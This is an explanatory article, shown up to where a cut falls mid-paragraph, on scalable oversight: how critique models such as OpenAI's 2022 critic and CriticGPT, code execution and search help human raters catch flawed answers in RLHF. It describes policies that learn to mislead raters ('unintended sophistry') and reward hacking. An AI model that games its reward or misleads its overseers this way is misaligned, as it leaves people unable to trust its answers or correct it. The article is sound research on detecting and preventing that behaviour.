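# Critique models and tools as aids for human raters: do they help catch misleading AI answers?

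## Why do flawed answers get past human raters, and what can an aid change?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, rely on human raters to judge the models' answers. Raters mark an answer correct or incorrect, score it on a scale, or say which of two answers they prefer. Developers use these verdicts to compare and train models. But raters miss errors, and their job gets harder as answers become longer and more technical. Researchers have therefore built aids for raters, mainly criticism from a second model, software that runs the code in an answer, and search results relevant to its factual claims. This work is called scalable oversight, or amplified oversight at Google DeepMind.

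### How a rating becomes a reward

Ratings enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer samples answers from the model being trained, called the policy, and raters score or rank them. Because a training run needs far more scores than people could supply, the developer trains a separate model, the reward model, to predict the raters' scores. An optimisation algorithm then gradually adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

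Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities in this procedure: whether an answer is correct, how an ordinary rater judges it under time pressure, and the score the reward model gives it. Training directly raises only the reward model's score, so correctness improves only to the extent that the score matches raters' judgments and those judgments are accurate.

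Random rating mistakes do limited harm because they fall on all sorts of answers and the reward model averages them out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an OpenAI project on model-written critiques of summaries, note that such noise stops mattering once there is enough data. Systematic mistakes are more harmful because the reward model learns them. Suppose raters approve 50% of wrong answers when they are short and 70% when they are long and confident. A reward model fitted to those verdicts will score long, confident answers higher. When the policy cannot get a question right, padding the answer still raises the reward, and training reinforces the padding because nothing in the training signal distinguishes that gain from a real improvement.

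Data from Google DeepMind suggest that raters share many of their errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people judged the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. They could research online but had no AI help, and their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the most common verdict on each sentence, from an average of 5.5 ratings, raised accuracy to 80.6%. If five raters were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The comparison is rough because the team counted ties as "inaccurate", but we would expect this shortfall if certain sentences fool many people.

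### Mistakes, misleading answers and trained ones

Some wrong answers are plain mistakes. The policy lacks the knowledge or slips, and the flaw is easy to see. Other wrong answers happen to mislead because they are fluent and well organised and the flaw is where few people look, though training did not push the policy to put it there. An answer can also mislead because training has led the policy to produce whatever features raters tend to approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues call this last case unintended sophistry. It arises under an ordinary reward, without anyone asking for deception. They distinguish it from the behaviour of models that researchers made misleading on purpose, and from exploits that fool nobody, such as a game-playing program that steered its boat in circles to hit the same target repeatedly for points.

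Researchers can seldom tell from a single wrong answer whether it is a plain mistake or one that training has shaped to pass inspection. They can, however, take questions that the policy gets wrong both before and after RLHF and check whether raters approve more of the wrong answers afterwards. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment, raters did. The distinction matters because an aid that catches plain mistakes may be much less effective against the second kind. The same researchers point out that most studies of aids up to 2024 did not test them on subtle, misleading errors.

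### Why raters miss things

The obvious reason flawed answers get past raters is lack of time. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website that collects preferences between models' answers, may spend about a minute on a comparison. Hurried raters rely on shortcuts, and earlier studies cited by Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. A long answer takes more time to check and also seems more thorough.

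Giving raters more time helps less than one might hope. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's contractors to review code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about fifty minutes per example. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than the models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to three causes, from most to least important: the reviewers wrote short reviews with few comments, they lacked specialised knowledge, such as knowledge of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

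### What each aid can supply

A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique of the answer's possible flaws. The critique is usually a list of comments, each attached to a quoted passage. It mostly helps with raters' limited time and attention, because it directs them to a particular line. It can also supply a fact the rater lacks, such as how a library function behaves on empty input. It offers weaker protection against persuasive wording because it is itself fluent model-written text, and a rater may follow it when it is wrong.

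Running the code deals with wording and appearance more directly, because a program's output doesn't depend on how tidy the code looks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes tests and answer keys as work done in advance that makes every later check quick. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but a set of tests with ample coverage can check it quickly. The result depends heavily on that coverage, since tests check only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

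Search results supply knowledge the rater lacks. Because they come from outside the answer, the rater can rely less on how confident the answer sounds. They help little when an answer is long, because someone still has to compare each claim with the evidence.

### Is a flaw easier to check than to find?

Critiques are useful only if a rater can judge them, and the usual argument is that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, a co-author of both OpenAI projects, gives the example of code: if someone names the faulty line and an input on which the program misbehaves, confirming the bug takes much less work than discovering it.

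One example in McAleese and colleagues' work fits this description. A user asks for a Python function that makes a list of *n* empty lists. The faulty version builds one empty list and repeats it *n* times, which looks right and prints correctly. But all *n* entries refer to the same list, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them. A reviewer might miss this, but one who has been told about the fault can confirm it in under a minute by making three lists, adding an item to the first and printing the result.

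Checking can take a lot of work even when the reports are specific. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, describes one such case. On 5 November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 reports of security vulnerabilities, with material for reproducing the problems. Stenberg spread them over several days to spare the team, and the maintainers, who know this code as well as anyone, worked hard to reach a first verdict on each. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and judged three not to be bugs at all. The suggested fix in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports pointed to real defects. The scanner was mostly wrong about how much the defects mattered, which a rater also has to judge before changing a score.

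For some questions the assumption fails because the critique is about as hard to judge as the answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of an answer about how to solve climate change. A critic may object on economic grounds, and judging that objection may require forecasting what climate change will do. Wei's example is a novel diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. A critique that the diet will damage people's health is no quicker to check than the claim that it will not.

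*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on 32 university graduates, using 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. On school mathematics, participants who answered for themselves were right 66% of the time. Those who judged a pair of other people's answers were right 82.5% of the time, and those who were also given two such judgements to assess were right 91% of the time. Each stage took about fifteen minutes per question.

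Part of that gain comes from seeing several people's work. When the researchers pooled judgements of answers by majority vote, at equal total effort, accuracy was 87% in mathematics, and in Chinese reading comprehension it matched that of the people who judged critiques. With answers and critiques from AI models, judging critiques still beat judging answers, but adding another level of critique brought no further gain. In mathematics with the larger of two models, accuracy fell from 70% to 66%. These critiques compared two answers rather than reporting one flaw, so the result supports the assumption only indirectly.

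A confirmed critique shows that an answer is flawed, but even where checking is easy, the lack of a convincing critique does not show that the answer is sound, because the critic may have missed the flaw too.

### Counting the errors

To measure how often raters are wrong, researchers need a gold label for each answer, meaning a verdict they treat as correct. It may come from a full test suite, from experts or from several careful readers without a time limit. Leike notes that a good test of an aid uses real tasks that are too hard for people to judge unaided, but nobody has the right verdict for such tasks. Researchers can instead plant a flaw in a real answer and show raters either the original or the altered version at random, with or without the aid. The planted flaw then serves as the gold label, but planted flaws may differ from natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues say theirs differed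 considerably.

The table below uses invented figures to compare two raters on 100 answers, 20 of them flawed. One rater works alone, and the other tends to believe a critic that reports problems freely.

| | Rater alone | Rater with an eager critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers rejected | 12 | 16 |
| Flawed answers approved (wrong approvals) | 8 | 4 |
| Sound answers approved | 76 | 64 |
| Sound answers rejected (false alarms) | 4 | 16 |
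| Recall | 12 of 20 = 60% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Precision | 12 of 16 = 75% | 16 of 32 = 50% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 80% |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the rater reports, and precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. The wrong-approval rate is the share of flawed answers that the rater approves, so the lone rater's rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Some papers call a wrong approval a false positive, while others use that term for a flaw that a critic invented, so a reader comparing figures has to check which is meant.

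The eager critic halves the number of flawed answers the rater approves but makes the rater less accurate overall. A rater who approved all 100 answers without reading them would also score 80%, so accuracy alone isn't very informative when most answers are sound.

The same measures apply to a critic's individual comments, where precision depends on what counts as a flaw. The curl reports had a precision of 11% when only confirmed vulnerabilities counted and 91% when defects of any kind did. Comments that are true but too minor to affect a rating are called nitpicks, and studies differ in whether they count them against the critic.

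### Four different results

Studies of aids report several kinds of success, and each can occur without the next. The easiest to achieve is getting raters to like the critique. When contractors compare critiques and prefer the model's, their preference is some evidence of quality, but McAleese and colleagues warn that style influences such preferences and can make a model look better than it is.

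A stronger result is that raters found more flaws, but their verdicts may still not improve. As the table shows, false alarms may rise too, or the extra flaws may be too minor to change a score. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, raters listed more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques. In a separate trial, raters chose between answers, and the researchers used the pooled choices of five unassisted people as the gold label. Critiques written by people improved a single rater's choices by a statistically significant margin. Model-written critiques gave small improvements within the noise, and the team dropped the set-up because detecting an effect took too much labelling. The models date from 2022, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current critics. Also, if a critique revealed a flaw that all five people had missed, a rater who acted on it would have counted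 as wrong under the gold label.

More accurate ratings may not produce a better policy. The proper test would be to train one policy on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ones, then compare the two. McAleese and colleagues judged this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They also noted that it might not, because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. Fewer mistakes, all about the same kind of answer, could then do more harm in training than a larger number of scattered ones.

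## Do people find more flaws when a model writes critiques for them?

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first careful test of model-written critiques. Raters who saw the critiques reported about 50% more flaws in summaries than raters who worked alone. Most of the extra flaws were minor, though, and raters may have reported more either because they had become better at spotting problems or because they accepted whatever the model suggested. The team therefore added a control with deliberately misleading summaries, which provides the study's best evidence.

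### The summaries and the critic

The raters judged summaries that each answered a question about one aspect of a text, such as a character's disappearance in a story or the duties of a government office. OpenAI's contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries, based on over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and other web pages. When asked about a story's setting, one summary placed it in a medieval kingdom, and a critique objected that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft.

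The team fine-tuned a large language model on more than 15,000 critiques that contractors had written of model-written summaries. Each critique had to make a single, specific objection, which the contractor graded as minor, medium, major or critical. Contractors then marked the model's own critiques as helpful or unhelpful, and the team used about 42,000 of these judgements to train the model to predict whether a person would find a critique valid and helpful. The team also trained the same model to write summaries, so the model-written summaries it critiqued were its own.

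This critic was weaker than the people it was meant to help. Contractors judged its critiques helpful less often than human-written ones. It also had no special knowledge, since everything a rater needed was in the passage. If it helped, it most likely did so by drawing attention to parts of a long text that raters had skimmed or skipped.

### What the raters did

Each rater received a question, a summary and a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. The team chose passages longer than those used in training because it expected the model's critiques to make more difference with them. It asked raters to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could, with no time limit, and to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

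Raters in the assisted condition also saw up to eight critiques from the model. The model wrote each one at a different "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, and the team removed duplicates. The interface sorted the remaining critiques by helpfulness score and displayed the score beside each one. This score was the model's own estimate of the probability that a person would find the critique valid and helpful. Raters could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it there.

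The model wrote some of the summaries. A contractor wrote others honestly, then wrote a further version with a deliberate flaw. The flaw was meant to be serious but slow to find, such as contradicting something the text only implies. Raters judged each of the three kinds of summary with and without help, which made six conditions. Each condition had a different rater, and none of the six had seen the passage before.

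Assisted raters reported more flaws in all three kinds of summary. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 54% and 5.6 for unassisted raters. The largest increase was in minor flaws, and most of the model's critiques were about omissions. But assisted raters also reported more major and critical flaws, and somewhat more factual errors.

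Assisted raters edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted raters wrote in total, but their overall count was only about 50% higher, so they must have written far fewer of their own. The model's suggestions therefore partly replaced the raters' own search for flaws.

Some of the lower ratings seem to come from nitpicks. For example, the unassisted rater found nothing wrong with a model-written summary listing the Isle of Man Treasury's responsibilities and gave it 7. The assisted rater gave it 5 after adopting a critique that the summary failed to call the Treasury the government's finance department. The model had given that critique a helpfulness score of only 0.17. The study did not measure how much of the overall fall in ratings came from cases like this.

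An earlier trial varied the number of critiques raters saw. Raters reported an average of 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. The increase could mean that the additional critiques pointed out more real flaws, but it could also mean that raters accepted a steady share of the critiques they were shown, valid or not.

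### Detection or mere acceptance?

The team used the misleading summaries to distinguish between these explanations. The writer of each summary had recorded the flaw they intended raters to find. Afterwards, the writer checked whether the raters' critiques covered that flaw and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid.

In one example, an honest summary stated that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by the police service and ministry staff. The misleading version replaced the police service with judges, though the text gives the ministry no authority over them. The unassisted rater complained only that the summary left out some responsibilities, while the assisted rater adopted a model-written critique that identified the false sentence.

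| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the intended flaw | 27% (±5) | 45% (±5) |
| Share of critiques the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 (±0.07) | 0.96 (±0.09) |
| Invalid critiques per summary (implied by the two rows above) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

Taken together, the first two rows show that raters found more of the planted flaws without becoming noticeably less selective. The difference in how often they found the flaw is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A rater who accepted all eight suggestions would find the intended flaw whenever it was among them, but would also accept the model's bad critiques. This would lower the share of valid critiques, but that share hardly changed.

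Even with assistance, raters missed the intended flaw more often than they found it. They also wrote roughly 70% more invalid critiques, because they wrote more critiques overall at about the same precision. The extra invalid critiques matter little if a second person checks each one, but more if every critique lowers a score.

A rater can also find a flaw without lowering the rating. In another misleading summary, soldiers came to take a girl's mother, but in the story they came for her father. The assisted rater adopted a correct critique, marked the flaw as critical and then gave the summary 7 out of 7, the rating for a perfect answer. This was probably a slip, but the experiment was a much better measure of whether raters found flaws than of whether their ratings were accurate.

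### Limits of the 2022 experiment

The control covers only summaries with a known flaw. The honest and model-written summaries had no gold label, so the study cannot give a false-alarm rate for sound answers. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one. They also found that raters agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful only about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on which of two summaries was better, so critiques were not clearly easier to judge than answers on this task.

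The critic also learned from critiques written by the same pool of contractors as the raters, and contractors planted the flaws too. It could therefore point out a flaw to one rater that another would have noticed, but the team thought it unlikely to produce a critique that no contractor would have written. This is a serious limit for training, because a policy gains most from making errors that nearly all raters miss, and a critic that imitates those raters would tend to miss them too.

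The task was not very hard for people either. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the company's own overview of the work, reports that evaluating a summary takes only about ten minutes. Raters could take longer, and the team had asked them to be thorough enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. Unassisted raters still missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws, so having no deadline did not make them careful. The experiment did not test whether critiques help hurried raters more or less. They might help more because there are more flaws left to find, or less because raters have no time to check the critiques.

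The team first ran the trial in which raters chose between two answers, where model-written critiques saved time without a clear gain in accuracy. It then turned to critique-writing, partly because it expected an effect to be easiest to measure there, so the positive result comes from a favourable setting. The same paper compares the model's ability to write, judge and criticise answers, and finds that the critic could not always describe the problems it could detect.

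### What later experiments add

OpenAI's next study, the CriticGPT work by McAleese and colleagues, switched to code with inserted bugs. Outside OpenAI, the closest repeat of the 2022 design also used code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic, in 12 small programs. Twenty-nine developers, almost all working professionals, wrote 72 reviews. They wrote a third of the reviews alone and started another third from a review by GPT-4.

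Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. They found more low-severity issues than developers working alone, but no more high-severity ones. The 2022 result was more encouraging because, although most of the additional flaws people found were minor, some were serious. Tufano and colleagues had only 24 reviews in each condition, so they could easily have missed a moderate increase in the number of high-severity issues found.

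An aid can also limit what people find. In their recordings, developers who worked alone commented on widely varying parts of the code, while those who started from a model's review concentrated on the places it had flagged. In the remaining third of the reviews, the researchers gave developers a review that correctly listed every planted problem and told them a model had written it. Developers still saved no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

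Translation raters seem to have been less prone to this narrowing. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) gave raters translations in which an AI system had marked likely errors. As a check, the researchers planted other errors and deliberately left them unmarked. Raters with the markings passed these checks 69% of the time, against 65% for raters without them, possibly because a translation is short enough to read in full. These raters spent under a minute on each segment, whereas a rater with a long passage or a program has more reason to look only at what the aid marks.

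In a larger trial, teams working without AI found significantly more major errors than teams that could consult ChatGPT, though this aid was a general chatbot and not a set of critiques. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which had seven hours to reproduce a published social science study and look for errors in its code. The organisers already knew of coding errors in the studies. The events took place between February and November 2024, so the models are now well out of date.

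Current models are much better at finding planted flaws on their own. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The 2022 critic mostly pointed out omissions, but it could compare the summary with the original passage, and a reviewer has no complete version of the paper to check against. Litvak did not count false alarms, and no human raters took part, so the test shows only how many real flaws a current critic could point out to a rater.

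No published study appears to have repeated the full 2022 design, including its human raters and intended flaws, with 2026 models. The closest is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short reason. Others worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had largely filled in. The most common answer among three raters was correct 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks.

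Those changes were small, but the difference was large on questions that the model got wrong when answering alone. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, raters' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with its candidate answers. On those Gemini got wrong, it was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with the subtasks. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the aids may not account for the whole difference. Critiques might also do less damage, because they raise objections that the rater can check, whereas these aids put forward answers. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that the 2022 gains have grown as models have improved.

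## How does CriticGPT work, and what did it catch?

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained in 2024 to find faults in ChatGPT's code. It learned from contractors' ratings of model-written critiques, whereas OpenAI's 2022 critic had learned mainly by imitating critiques that contractors wrote. Most of the rated critiques were of code in which the rater had just hidden a bug. CriticGPT caught far more hidden bugs than other contractors did, and contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone.

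### From a hidden bug to a trained critic

McAleese and colleagues started with questions and answers from ChatGPT's training data. They kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python and used only the largest block of code in each. A contractor then added a subtle bug to the code and described it in a review comment, as if they had found it in someone else's work. In the example of the function that returns *n* references to a single list, ChatGPT's original code was correct and the contractor added the bug.

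To avoid bugs that were too easy, contractors tested each one on an existing critic. They sampled three critiques of the altered code and checked that at least one missed the bug. If all three found it, they looked for a trickier bug. This requirement was mild, since the critic could still catch the bug two times out of three, and the team did not enforce it strictly. Even so, the bugs became noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find. The team also updated the critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors had to test many of the bugs against an early version of CriticGPT.

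The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. On scales from 1 to 7, the contractor rated whether each critique mentioned the hidden bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to rate their own descriptions more highly than other people did, but they occasionally found a model's critique more helpful than their own.

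The remaining steps are standard RLHF. The contractors' overall rankings of critiques are used to train a reward model, and the critic is then trained to score well on it. When the finished system reviews an answer, a search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques and picks one by weighing the reward model's score against the number of problems raised.

Judging from the token counts McAleese and colleagues report, the training set had about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint, but CriticGPT's fine-tuning used less computing power, so the team also trained a version of ChatGPT with less computing power for a fairer comparison. CriticGPT had better precision and recall than that version on natural bugs, even without the search procedure, so the gain seems to come from the data.

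### Why hide bugs instead of rating critiques of ordinary answers?

Having contractors rate critiques of ChatGPT's unmodified answers would have been a weaker way to train the critic. Many of those answers have no serious fault, so a critic learns little from critiques of them. When there is a fault, the contractor may not know about it and so cannot tell that a critique has missed it. A critique may also make an obscure claim about a software library that the contractor has no good way to check. In these cases style is likely to influence the rating, and the reward model would learn to favour critiques that merely sound expert, which is the same problem the critic was meant to solve.

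A contractor who has just hidden a bug knows exactly what it is, so whether a critique mentions it is close to a factual question. Pairs of contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned the bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained invented problems. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug.

To test whether training on hidden bugs helped, the team trained critics only on unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both hidden and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that contractors' disagreements about unaltered code produced a poor reward model. GPT-4 scored this comparison, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than a human evaluation.

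However, a known bug helps the contractor rate only part of a critique. The contractor must still judge whether the critic's other comments describe real problems. We therefore expect this method to improve recall more reliably than precision.

Edited code might also carry some trace of the edit, which a critic could learn to look for instead of the bug. To check, the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests the edits left no obvious trace. On the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the hidden bug about 54% of the time. Critics could therefore often describe problems that a classifier had missed, whereas the critic in the 2022 work could not always describe problems that it could detect.

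### The unsafe path check

OpenAI illustrates CriticGPT with a naturally occurring mistake by ChatGPT. The user asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses access to anything outside the directory "/safedir". The question comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), a study in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

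ChatGPT's function first converts the requested path into a full path from the root of the file system, which removes detours such as "..". It then uses `startswith` to check whether the result begins with "/safedir". This check correctly accepts "/safedir/notes.txt" and rejects "/home/notes.txt", but it also accepts "/safedir_private/keys.txt", which is in a different directory whose name begins with the same characters. CodeQL's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a documentation page for a code-scanning tool, describes the same well-known mistake in Java and gives it a security severity of 9.3.

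CriticGPT quoted the faulty line and commented that using `startswith` there was insecure, because users could exploit it with similarly named directories or symbolic links. A symbolic link is an entry in one directory that points to a file somewhere else. If "/safedir" contains a link to a password file, the link's path begins with "/safedir", so the function will open the password file. A rater who had overlooked these problems could confirm the directory-name problem in about a minute by calling the function with the path of a file in a similarly named directory.

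The critique also recommended using `commonpath` or a more robust method. According to Python's *os.path* documentation, `commonpath` returns the longest sub-path that two paths share, so it would not treat "/safedir_private" as "/safedir". It doesn't resolve symbolic links, though, so the programmer also needs `realpath`, which replaces links with the locations they point to. A rater would be right to lower the answer's score because of this critique, even though the suggested call is not a complete fix.

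The announcement shows only this comment. The full critique, in the paper's appendix, includes two more criticisms, that the function opens files only for reading and that its error messages might reveal sensitive details. It ends with a statement that all of the issues must be addressed. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstates the severity of these two issues. A rater therefore has to recognise which of the three comments should change the score, and can't rely on the critic's tone to do so.

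### What the critic caught

The team evaluated critiques on two sets of faulty code. One contained hidden bugs that they had held back from training. The other contained natural mistakes by ChatGPT that a rater had already noticed during ordinary work, scoring the answer low and pointing out a clear problem. The hidden bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

CriticGPT caught far more of the hidden bugs than the contractors did, even though they were experienced and spent about fifty minutes on each example. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing their source preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time. Special training explains only part of the advantage, because ordinary ChatGPT, when prompted for a critique, also caught substantially more hidden bugs than people did.

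The comparison is biased both against CriticGPT and in its favor. Contractors had chosen bugs that a critic sometimes missed, which should make CriticGPT's result look worse than it would on an unselected set. But CriticGPT had trained on thousands of bugs that the same pool of contractors had hidden in the same way. The researchers also think some people could beat their models. The contractors represent the people OpenAI was paying to rate answers, who are the more relevant comparison for RLHF, rather than the best human reviewers.

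Training on hidden bugs also had a drawback. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. As a result, it did relatively better on hidden bugs than on natural ones, and on natural ones it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. The search procedure restored much of the missing coverage by producing longer critiques.

The natural bugs are more realistic, but a person had already caught every one of them, so they cannot show how well the critic finds mistakes that raters miss. Another trial provides partial evidence on that. CriticGPT found serious problems in answers that a rater had marked as flawless, and most of those answers were not code.

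### What does the 63% figure compare?

OpenAI has reported a 63% preference rate for two different comparisons. McAleese and colleagues write in their paper's abstract that contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on naturally occurring errors. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases on naturally occurring bugs. Both statements are correct, because the two comparisons happened to give almost the same result.

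| Comparison on natural bugs that raters had already caught | Preference rate | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over an unassisted contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT over an unassisted contractor | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

At the more familiar 95% level, the intervals would be about twice as wide, but all three would still lie above 50%. In the first two rows, CriticGPT beat ordinary ChatGPT and the contractors by the same margin, which suggests that their critiques were roughly equally good on this set. All of these rates are much closer to 50% than the 80% rate on hidden bugs. This may be partly because the natural bugs were easier, so the human critiques were more likely to cover the main problem.

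The announcement also opens by stating that people with CriticGPT "outperform" people without it 60% of the time. The figure comes from the last row, where a second contractor read both critiques and preferred the assisted one in about 60% of cases. It does not mean that assisted contractors caught 60% more bugs or gave more accurate ratings.

### People and critic together

In the team condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them or add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, less often edited the wording, and seldom added new ones. They therefore mainly filtered CriticGPT's list, much as the raters in 2022 had mostly adopted critiques and written few themselves.

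Teams of people and CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. The teams invented fewer problems and made fewer nitpicks than CriticGPT, though more than unassisted people did. When critiques were equally comprehensive, teams made fewer unfounded complaints than any of the models alone.

So people mostly improved precision. On the natural bugs, adding a person did not make critiques more popular. CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to those of unassisted contractors 62.8% of the time, and the teams' critiques were preferred 60.4% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. People who rarely add comments will also rarely fill in what the critic missed. If contractors working alone catch some bugs that the critic misses, pre-filled comments may cause a team to miss some of those bugs. This fits Tufano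 and colleagues' recordings, in which developers who started from a model's review concentrated on the places it had flagged.

These results all concern the quality of critiques, but RLHF needs a score or a choice between answers. McAleese and colleagues tried to measure whether critics improve such choices. They used difficult programming-contest problems with test suites, and for each problem they sampled ChatGPT many times to get one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to decide which solution was correct, without running the code. Some also saw a model's critique of each solution.

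The critiques gave no statistically significant improvement. Contractors became much less accurate as the problems got harder, so a useful critic had plenty of room to help. The researchers suspect an imbalance in computing effort, because finding a correct solution had taken many attempts while each critique was a single attempt, and the critics could not spot the bugs in the failed solutions. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure, so the trial is weak evidence about the final CriticGPT. But it came closest of the project's experiments to measuring the accuracy of ratings.

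### Short code and bugs in one place

The altered answers in the training set averaged about 400 tokens (word fragments), and 95% were under about 700. Each was a single block of code, so the critic did not have to open other files or work out how a change would affect the rest of a project. The method also works best on bugs that a reviewer can tie to one quoted passage. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs caused by many separate lines interacting. Such bugs are common in real software and harder to explain to a rater.

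OpenAI warned that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to correctly judge the answer to an extremely complex task. It also acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing critiques that described nonexistent problems.

In June 2024 OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labelling pipeline. About eighteen months later, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had shaped OpenAI's later methods but had not been suitable for practical deployment. They also described a successor that can read a whole project and run code. Trębacz also worked on CriticGPT, so this assessment comes from inside the project.

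### Do better ratings produce a better policy?

McAleese and colleagues thought it too expensive to compare policies trained with and without critique-assisted ratings, and nobody appears to have published that comparison with human raters since. In 2026, three groups studied parts of the question using a model in place of the human rater.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked only at the ratings. A weaker model judged whether a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems were correct. The judge read the stronger model's defence of its answer, either alone or with a critique from another model. With three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic reduced the judge's wrong approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrong rejections stayed about the same. With the other two pairs, it had no effect.

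The reduction in wrong approvals is encouraging for training. Elasky and colleagues argue that a wrong approval reinforces flawed reasoning in the policy, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. This is plausible when wrong rejections are scattered. But if a critic consistently flags one sound way of writing code, the policy will learn to avoid it, which is the kind of new bias McAleese and colleagues worried about.

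Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies oversight by debate between models, used best-of-*n* selection as a low-compute substitute for training. The researchers sampled *n* answers to each question and kept the one that a judge model scored highest. Increasing *n* imitates stronger training pressure because the chosen answer fits the judge's preferences more closely. On ten programming problems, when the judge saw no critiques, increasing *n* raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of chosen programs that were correct. Showing the judge a critique of each program removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference.

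The Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the missing test because it trained policies. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that solved competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution without knowing the right answer, and its verdicts determined the reward. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the policy model also acted as a critic, a role that earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution.

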